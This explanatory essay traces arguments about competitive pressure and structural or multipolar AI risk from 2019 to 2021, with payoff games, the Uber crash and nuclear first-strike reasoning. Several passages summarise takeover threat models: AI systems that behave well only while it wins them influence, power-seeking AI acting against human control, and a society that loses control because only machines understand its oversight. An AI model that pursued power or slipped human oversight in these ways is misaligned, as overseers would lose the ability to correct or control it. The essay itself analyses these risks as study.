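# Competitive pressure in accounts of structural risk and multipolar AI failure, 2019 to 2021

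## The six texts and the ideas they share

Structural risk and multipolar failure are names for a group of arguments about how artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster even if nobody intends harm and no single machine breaks. In these arguments, companies and governments hand decisions over to AI systems because their rivals do. Each would lose something by stopping alone, so they continue until people can no longer take back control. Six texts from 2019 to 2021 contain most of the reasoning. All six make some use of competitive pressure, meaning the money, power or security an actor expects to lose if it holds back while its rivals do not, but some depend on it much more than others.

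### The texts in order

Political scientists Remco Zwetsloot of Yale and Allan Dafoe of Oxford published *Thinking About Risks From AI* on the national security website Lawfare on 11 February 2019. They argued that AI can make harm more likely by changing the incentives people face, even when nobody misuses it and every system behaves as its makers intended. They called such risks structural.

A month later Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, posted *What failure looks like* on the discussion forum LessWrong (Christiano, 2019). He expected machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to cause two problems. It would make people far better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they cannot, and it would sometimes produce systems that behave well only as long as good behaviour wins them influence.

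The third text, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, has a wider subject. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, circulated it as a working paper in 2018 and published it in *Global Policy* in November 2019. The paper proposes that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are weak and people's motives vary widely. He treats the hypothesis as an open question. His main examples come from nuclear physics and biology. The paper is relevant here because it explains how a new technology can give ordinary, self-interested actors reasons to do ruinous things.

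The other three came out within weeks of each other in 2021. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, posted the first, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), on 31 March. He argued that humanity could die out through AI without any one person, company or machine being the cause, because competition to produce would push people aside regardless of which firms took each step. His post reminded Christiano of a story he had written some months before, which he put online on 7 April as *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021). It describes a society that corrects every AI failure it can detect and still loses control, because eventually only machines understand the systems that detect failures.

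In the same month, Joseph Carlsmith finished *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and he posted it to the preprint server arXiv in 2022. The report (Carlsmith 2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Two of these are that people will have strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan how to gain power, and that some of these systems will seek power against human wishes. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

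The six texts consist of arguments, historical analogies and imagined futures rather than experiments, and the imagined futures are not always forecasts. Christiano wrote his 2021 story so that alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He guessed that it sat around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The authors also worked in one small community. Dafoe's research centre was part of Bostrom's institute, Critch cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and Carlsmith cites Christiano's 2019 essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected authors would be.

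Several of the writers wanted to replace a familiar picture in which a powerful, malicious AI system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano opens *What failure looks like* with that picture and says that failure will probably look different. Carlsmith gives less attention than earlier writers to a sudden jump in capabilities or to one actor who comes to dominate the world, and he does not think the core argument needs either. Critch's stories have no single culprit. Some of these accounts still involve hostile AI systems, however. Carlsmith's whole argument concerns AI systems that work against human control, and so does half of Christiano's 2019 essay.

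Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized policy analysts' habit of sorting every AI risk into misuse or accident, which they thought fixed attention on the last person or device in a long causal chain. Bostrom was responding to the optimistic assumption that the world can manage the downsides of any technology it invents.

The idea that competition can ruin all the competitors predates the six texts, and Critch credits earlier writing for it, notably two essays by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, collected examples of what he called multipolar traps, contests in which those who sacrifice some other value for a competitive advantage pull ahead of those who refuse. Moloch, a name he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, is his figurative name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone hates it. In one example, scientists might all prefer better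 statistical methods, but any who switch alone will report fewer striking discoveries than their colleagues. Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined a battery maker that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots, each time because profit rises. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and it makes batteries only for the trucks that carry raw materials. However, he thought that a closed loop with no human customers could form only by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people and later ones to those companies. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive before a whole economy could grow up around such a loop. Critch's production web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and stop needing people, closely resembles this scenario. Critch also cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of AI developers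 who race at the expense of safety.

### Alignment, proxies, takeoff and polarity

Christiano's 2019 predictions apply to a world that has failed to solve intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the system's motive, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges, because its mistake is about the facts. Christiano gave the same definition on the podcast AXRP (2021) in December 2021. Participants in the 2021 debate also used the term "single-single alignment" for the case of one system serving one person or organisation. A system can serve its owner faithfully in this sense while the owner competes with other owners whose systems are just as faithful.

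The word "outer" in the title of Christiano's second story comes from a further division of the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the goal people train a system on matches what they want, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system adopts that goal or picks up a different one. In the 2021 story, the inner problem turns out to be surprisingly small, and the trouble comes from the training goal.

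Training goals go wrong so easily because they are usually proxies, measurable stand-ins for things people care about but cannot measure directly. Reported crime stands in for crime, profit for the value a company gives its customers, and a survey answer about life satisfaction for a good life. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them, and the figures alone don't show which has happened. Human organisations already exploit such gaps between the proxy and the real goal. Christiano worries that machine learning widens them, because it lets people search an enormous number of strategies for whichever one improves the measured result.

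How much time anyone would have to notice depends on takeoff speed, the pace at which AI goes from noticeably useful to far beyond human ability. Writers use "slow" to mean very different things. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the scale from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent in recent decades. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could therefore still be over within ten years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale. For the 2021 story, Christiano guessed that it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a world that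 already seems strange to one that AI has transformed beyond recognition, and he set the story near the 3-year end.

The speed of AI takeoff affects how much competitive pressure laboratories face. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a continuous acceleration spread over many more people. If one laboratory pulls ahead of everyone in a week, its rivals have no time to put pressure on it or to come under pressure themselves. Christiano concedes in *What failure looks like* that faster progress makes the broad deployment his account assumes less likely. With a fast enough takeoff, his expectations move back towards the old picture, with the same basic problems occurring inside one lab. A very slow takeoff also weakens his account, since he thinks people would then have time to solve the problems. His version of competitive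 ruin therefore fits a takeoff slow enough for many rivals to hold powerful systems but too fast for them to repair what goes wrong.

Critch is less committed to any particular speed. A unipolar scenario has one AI-equipped superpower and a multipolar scenario has several, and either can unfold slowly or fast. He wrote multipolar stories at both speeds to show that the pressures he describes do not depend on the pace. Bostrom uses "unipolar" in a related but more political sense, for a world order with a single highest-level decision-maker, and he considers such an order a possible protection. In his view, the multipolar condition that creates the danger in Critch's stories is part of what may have to end.

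### Two games

Two simple games illustrate how rivals who feel the same pressure may still be in quite different situations. The games and their numbers do not come from the six texts. In both games, two AI companies each choose between caution, which means testing a system thoroughly before release, and rushing it to market. Higher numbers are better for the company that gets them.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
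|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 each | 4 each |
| One rushes, one is cautious | 4 for the one that rushes, 1 for the cautious one | 3 for the one that rushes, 1 for the cautious one |
| Both rush | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival is cautious gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival rushes, the company gets 2 points by rushing and 1 by being cautious. Rushing is better in both cases, so both companies rush and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. Trust does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will be cautious still gains a point by rushing.

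In the assurance game, a company that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3. A company should rush only if it expects its rival to rush. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be cautious, the expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* for caution and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for rushing. Caution has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is above one half.

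In both games, a company that chooses unilateral restraint, which means holding back with no assurance that its rivals will do the same, gets 1 instead of 2 if its rival rushes. We therefore cannot tell which game companies are playing from proof that they feel competitive pressure. That depends on what a company would do if it were sure its rival would hold back, which is much harder to observe.

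The remedies also differ. Companies in an assurance game need good evidence of each other's intentions, and an inspection or a public commitment might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need a penalty for rushing of more than 1 point, and someone has to detect violations. If inspectors detect only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 2 points. Coordination capacity, the ability of rivals to reach, monitor and enforce an agreement that each prefers to open competition, is therefore much harder to achieve in the prisoner's dilemma.

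Alexander's traps include both prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games. *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's page of extracts from his 2014 essay, classifies overfishing as a prisoner's dilemma. This is right, because a boat gains from an extra catch whatever the others do. The scientists' situation is closer to an assurance game, because Alexander says each would adopt the better methods if everybody else did.

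Both games are highly simplified. Two players each choose once, and the numbers are the payoffs they expect, which may be far from what they get. If both companies knew that both rushing would destroy them, the 2 in the bottom row would fall below 1, and a company facing a reckless rival would do better to hold back. So in any account where competition drives actors into catastrophe, they must doubt the danger, care too little about it, or believe that their own restraint would not prevent it.

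The texts often give only some of the payoffs. At one stage of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the United States could still switch off its automated economy, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Christiano does not say whether the United States would stop if it were sure that China would too. If it would, the two countries lack trust; if not, they lack someone to enforce an agreement.

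## How incentives can make one actor's caution irrelevant

A company that is cautious while its rival rushes loses out in both of these games. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argue that, in many situations, one actor's better behaviour would barely change the level of risk. Their article is short and relies mainly on examples, so its argument depends heavily on how sound they are.

### The last step in a causal chain

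Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the headings of misuse and accidents too narrow. Misuse covered unethical uses of AI, such as faking a video to cause political disruption, and accidents covered systems that behaved in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They argued that governments thinking only in these terms focus on the last step before the harm, with measures such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous products and punishment for offenders, and overlook earlier steps where they might have done more good.

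Social scientists distinguish between what particular people choose to do (agency) and the environment and incentives in which they choose (structure). An analyst of misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology. An analyst of accidents asks how to make an engineer more patient, competent or careful. Both look for a single agent whose better behaviour would greatly reduce the danger. The structural view starts from cases where no such agent exists. A risk's main causes are structural if the risk would have stayed much the same had one actor behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

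There are two reasons why one actor's caution might not matter, and the avalanche illustrates only one of them. The first is that many other actors may be able to trigger the same disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that ten laboratories each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 percent. If one laboratory becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 87 percent. With two laboratories instead of ten, the same improvement would cut the risk from 36 percent to 20 percent.

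The other reason is that when a cautious company gives up customers, a reckless rival may take them over, leaving the amount of dangerous activity unchanged. This replacement can happen with only two companies, but they must be competing, whereas the ten laboratories in the calculation need not be.

The article's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railway schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, but their schedules forced governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves to decide whether to mobilize while they were still unsure what their neighbours intended.

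By this test, the cause was structural, though that answer is not very secure. If one country's generals had been more patient, their neighbours' timetables would have stayed the same, and their own army might have been caught unprepared. Looser schedules everywhere would have given every government more time. But only a handful of governments took part in the crisis of July 1914, so a decision by one of them to wait could have changed a great deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that scholars still argue over how much the railways mattered, and they use the case only to illustrate a kind of cause.

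### How AI changes incentives

The article then considers how AI affects incentives and how incentives affect AI. The first concern is that AI could push even competent, well-meaning leaders into costly or risky choices. Apart from the danger that AI could expose nuclear forces to a first strike, the main security example is cyber operations.

Many analysts expect AI to help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders. Breaking into a foreign network takes preparation, so a state that waits for a crisis may be too late to see an attack coming or to answer it. It can get earlier warning by entering its rivals' networks in peacetime. But a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether its purpose is surveillance or sabotage, and so has a reason to carry out intrusions of its own. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. If AI makes intrusions more damaging, acting second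 becomes more dangerous, and a state with purely defensive aims has more reason to intrude early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

One state's restraint would do little here, because its rivals would still be afraid and still have the tools to intrude. The states might all prefer that nobody intrude, which would make this an assurance game. But they can't easily assure each other that they are holding back, because intrusions are meant to go unnoticed.

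Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a new technology blurs the line between attack and defence, spreads easily, adds to uncertainty, sets private gain against public harm or a system's safety against its performance, or makes a contest look as if the winner will take everything. Only some of these questions are about competition, and the same is true of the article's social examples. AI could produce monopolies if it favours large companies, put people out of work if machines become more attractive than labour, and erode privacy if data becomes easier to collect and sell. A government with no rival to fear might still build a surveillance system simply because AI had made it cheap. Structural risk is therefore a wider idea than competitive pressure.

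### The Uber crash

The article illustrates the effect of incentives on AI with a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, the ride-hailing company, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also worried about their careers and felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

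The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after the article appeared, and it supports only part of this story. The car's sensors did detect Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, changing the label several times without ever identifying her as a pedestrian. With each change, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. The commentators who blamed the car's perception were therefore partly right.

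The car had two emergency braking systems. Uber's software was designed to wait one second after it recognized an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. It would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. Volvo, which made the car, had installed its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. The NTSB's report does not attribute either decision to competitors' cars or a wish to impress the chief executive.

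That silence is only weak evidence against the motives in the article. A company under investigation has good reason to offer technical explanations, and the NTSB was investigating a crash, not the company's internal politics. The evidence for the motives comes from journalists. In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. They said the unit's leaders feared cancellation and wanted to give the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a pleasant demonstration ride. A planning document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of the year.

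Two days after that document circulated, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, so it was safer to rely on the operator. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a short article for the same outlet, that the wish to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive. The NTSB's preliminary report fits either explanation. According to the report, as quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicles Rely on Humans to Brake in Emergencies* (2018), Uber kept automatic braking off to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

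There is fair evidence, mostly from unnamed employees, that people at Uber felt pressure from above. There is less evidence for the claim that engineers disabled the brake because they feared looking worse than competitors, although the same employees described pressure to catch up with rivals.

Uber's self-driving car tests are a better example, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't mention them. In the autumn of 2017, Uber reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars, and the board concluded that it removed a safeguard. According to Business Insider, the whole industry at the time judged progress by how many miles a car drove without human help, and Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Unassisted miles are a proxy for driving skill, and a company can raise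 the figure either by improving the car or by making its operators reluctant to take the wheel.

Even so, the crash fails the article's own test. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react to prevent the crash. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, its own braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed of impact to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. By the time Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking commands took priority, and put a second person back in each car. One company's caution could evidently do much to prevent its own crashes. In November 2019, however, Arizona's rules still allowed other developers to test cars there exactly as Uber had done.

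So the Uber case supports the claim that incentives help cause accidents, but not the stronger claim that one actor's caution makes no difference.

### Rules at home and between countries

If pressure leads engineers to take risks, better engineering will not be enough, and someone has to change the pressure. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, legislatures, agencies and courts often do this within a country through regulation and legal liability, which all the companies know about and accept, even if grudgingly. In the two games, a penalty on every company lowers the payoff from rushing for all of them, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a careless one will undercut it.

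According to the article, the main obstacle to this at home is usually regulators' lack of money and expertise. The Uber investigation suggests a lack of will as well. The federal road safety agency asked developers to submit safety assessments voluntarily. The NTSB found that 16 had done so, while California alone had given 62 developers permits to test. The board also concluded that the federal agency then had no plans to write safety standards for automated driving. Arizona asked almost nothing of companies that kept a person in the car.

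Other states had more success, sometimes without compulsion. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, yet all six developers testing there had obtained one because it served as a stamp of approval. A rule can also unintentionally create a bad incentive. California required companies to report how often their systems disengaged and handed control back, and critics said a developer could improve its figures by letting the system stay in control in doubtful situations.

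Countries have a harder problem. They would also need competent regulators, but no legitimate authority above them could impose even an ideal set of rules. The article illustrates this with autonomous weapons. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, said he thought his country would pursue them only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. Taken at face value, his statement fits an assurance game, since it implies that the United States would hold back if others did. However, a government could easily say the same while preparing to do the opposite.

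Without a central authority, countries have to rely on shared norms and institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list four things these need:

- a sufficiently common definition of the problem
- agreement on where to draw the lines
- technical means of monitoring those lines
- political means of credibly punishing anyone who crosses them

The four conditions match the three parts of coordination capacity fairly closely. The first two allow rivals to reach an agreement, the third lets them monitor it, and the fourth lets them enforce it. If any one is missing, the whole effort can fail. States could agree to stay out of one another's power grids, for example, and still be unable to tell who had broken in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that success is not certain even if all four conditions hold, though they find some encouragement in past treaties. They recommend starting while relations are calm and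 bringing in historians and social scientists, who study how wars and other bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. They spend less time on why a harmful situation persists once it exists, and Critch later remarked that they say little about control loops, the feedback that keeps a process going.

### Arguments over the categories

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. They considered it a mistake to treat structural risk as a third category beside those two, as readers had soon begun to do. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

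They still found two groups of cases useful. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers who publish powerful models to build their reputations may make them available to people who spread misinformation. The second is dangers that AI makes more likely, even if no AI system is involved at the final step, such as a nuclear war that starts because better data analysis has exposed missile sites. They put the Uber crash in the first group, repeated the story about competitors, and mistakenly said that the crash killed a passenger.

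Clarke and Whittlestone also say that some stories of gradual AI takeover, including both of Christiano's, can unfold without malice or incompetence and so are neither misuse nor accidents. They are treating an accident as harm from incompetence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead define it as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. The systems in Christiano's stories do behave that way, so the stories are accidents by that definition.

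Clarke later lost some confidence in the scheme. In a comment under the post, he wrote that talk of perspectives mostly adds a confusing abstraction. He said that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each case by the cause mostly responsible, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean. His view seems to fit the Uber crash. An operator broke the rules, managers rarely checked the videos that would have caught her, and the company had reasons to put as many cars as it could on the road.

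The machine learning researcher David Krueger wanted to keep the idea of structural risk and drop the categories of accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, as it is with climate change. He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted it to happen. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but in his view many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objected less to the two words than to treating them as the only options.

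Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words can have the opposite effect. People who call a product failure an accident still assign blame, as they did to Boeing after the crashes of its 737 MAX airliners. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will miss the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

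The Uber investigation gives some support to both Krueger and Shah. Bruce Landsberg, vice chairman of the NTSB, made the same complaint about the word "accident" as Krueger. He wrote in a concurring statement that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. The board's work also fits Shah's description of how people respond when a technology fails. It named the distracted operator as the probable cause, then listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain". Professional accident investigators, at least, could look beyond the final step without a new category.

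The new category better fits cases like one that Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described in the discussion under Krueger's post. Two countries are at war, and each tells its AI to help it win. Each system does roughly what its generals want, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, since the systems did not defy their designers, and he would not necessarily call it misuse either. The case also meets the counterfactual test better than the Uber crash does, because a country that held back its own AI would still have faced its enemy's.

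### Structural risk in later classifications

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., April 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adopts a version of this category and separates structural risks from misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment here means that a system knowingly does something its developers did not intend, and a mistake means that it causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's design could have prevented alone. This turns Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test into a definition. The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which a single developer can do more about.

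The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, also has three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The third is similar to structural risk but not identical. It covers broad effects on society, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. A danger can be systemic because it affects many people, even if one actor could have prevented it.

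Databases of AI incidents are less able to record incentives. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents from the news, gives each one a single causal tag with three parts: whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. None of the eight possible combinations records commercial pressure. Such a tag for the Uber crash would cover the last step but not why Uber had only one person in the car.

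Public complaints may not reveal how competition affects AI developers' caution. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares a classification of AI harms drawn from Reddit comments with a broader one from MIT that includes competitive dynamics. The Reddit classification only partly covers this topic, with one category for misleading claims and hype by AI vendors. Users can notice when a company exaggerates, but they can rarely tell which safety tests it skipped to keep up with a rival.

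## Why striking first or adding a small harm can become rational

A bad incentive is dangerous only if ordinary actors act on it, and Bostrom describes two situations in which they would. In one, a government attacks because it fears that its rival is about to. In the other, millions of people each do a little damage because it is convenient and because one person's restraint would make no noticeable difference. Both are part of a wider theory of how inventions could ruin the civilization that makes them.

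### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been mostly white, for beneficial inventions, with others in shades of grey, for mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The semi-anarchic default condition, which the world would have to leave to be safe from it, has three features:

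- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of recognizably human motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

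He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. No recorded fall in world GDP has been that large, and in the Great Depression it fell by 15 percent or less. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government.

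A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, people with very unusual motives, can carry it out. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Competition plays no part in this vulnerability because it depends on those unusual motives, which his Type-2 vulnerabilities do not require.

### Striking first out of fear

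In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, under the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. Bostrom's main example, "safe first strike", is an altered version of the Cold War. Many nuclear strategists think the real Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, or enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. Until then, American war plans had leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis.

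Missile submarines helped most, because strategists thought that no attacker could find and sink them all at once. Keeping bombers constantly in the air also helped, but it was expensive and risked accidents. A large enough force of missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but it could also threaten the other side with a first strike. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, nuclear weapons more fragile and missile launches very hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, or at least believed that it would.

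A simple calculation, not Bostrom's own, illustrates how weaker retaliation can make striking first rational. Suppose a country would lose *L* if it were struck first, *c* if it struck first, and nothing if neither side struck. If it expects its rival to strike with probability *q*, waiting has an expected loss of *qL*, so striking first is the better choice when *q* is greater than *c*/*L*. Let *L* be 100. If the rival could retaliate strongly, *c* might be 60, and the government would have reason to strike first only if it thought an attack more than 60 percent likely. If new technology for tracking submarines cut *c* to 10, any probability above 10 percent would be enough.

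Each side's fear also increases the other's. If *c* is 10 and each government sees a 5 percent chance that its rival is set on war, both should wait. Now suppose each also sees a 10 percent chance that a rival with no wish for war is frightened enough to strike anyway. Each government's estimate of *q* rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 percent, and striking becomes the better choice. A rival that does the same calculation will conclude that an attack is coming and have even more reason to strike first. If *c* were 60, the same suspicions would leave both governments far below the threshold for striking.

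This is an assurance game, since both countries do best if neither strikes. But waiting can require far more trust than caution did in the game between the two AI companies, where caution was the better choice if the rival was more likely than not to be cautious. With *c* at 10, a government should wait only if it is at least 90 percent sure its rival will wait.

Bostrom also imagines technologies that make conquest profitable, for instance by raising the value of land or raw materials. If the gains were larger than the costs, *c* would be negative, and attacking would be the better choice even against a rival certain to stay peaceful. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not remove the incentive to attack.

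### Adding a small harm

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating, even if no single actor could cause that devastation alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. Fossil fuels might also have been more plentiful, and clean energy more expensive. People would burn fuel for the same ordinary reasons as now.

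Bostrom thinks that very small rewards could be enough to tempt people to add a small harm. Suppose an action would devastate civilization if half the world's population took it. He suggests that half might take it to save less than 1 percent of their yearly income each. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 percent to tempt them instead of 1, they would avoid disaster only in cases where the saving fell between those two figures.

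According to Bostrom, one actor's decision to be more careful may not help much with a Type-2a vulnerability and would do basically nothing about Type-2b. How much it helps with Type-2a depends on whether the rival can see the caution. In the calculation above, a country that could prove it would never strike first would reduce its rival's *q* to zero and remove the rival's reason to attack. In the Type-2b case, a driver who gives up a car, even publicly, doesn't change anyone else's reasons for driving. Type-2b therefore meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test for structural risk more clearly than a standoff between two superpowers does.

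### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers several defences and finds that most would work only partly. Stopping all invention is impossible and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing what people want would not help against Type-1 vulnerabilities unless it reached almost every would-be destroyer. It is more likely to work against Type-2a vulnerabilities, where only a few governments may matter. For example, the ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the states involved felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

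For Type-1, Bostrom concludes that states would need extremely effective preventive policing to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Policing would do much less to prevent Type-2 harms. A government with perfect control of its own territory may still want to launch a first strike, and he notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on those states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Such a government might also refuse to cut its emissions while others paid to cut theirs. Polluters are fairly easy to identify after the fact, so the harder task is to get enough states to adopt the rules.

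His general answer to Type-2 dangers is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. He writes that this would make the first-strike problem trivial. The governing body could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. Some Type-1 dangers would require both global governance and policing within states, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone.

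### Whether AI makes a first strike safer

AI is a small part of Bostrom's paper. He lists it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and drone swarms as a possible source of a future "safe first strike". In a footnote, he says advances in AI, remote sensing, data processing, drones and delivery systems are already threatening nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. In another, he considers a ruler whose AI police could suppress any revolt and whose robots could replace workers. Such a ruler would have less to lose by killing much of the population, though Bostrom thinks the ruler would often have less reason to do so as well.

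Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that AI, combined with other new technologies, might let some states track and perhaps destroy previously secure missiles, submarines and command systems. Even a state with defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. They said it "remains to be seen" how plausible this scenario is.

Later work describes more ways this could happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI systems that pinpoint mobile launchers, and a missile shield that blocks retaliation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres or nuclear weapons very quickly, and that involving AI in military decisions could make major wars more likely.

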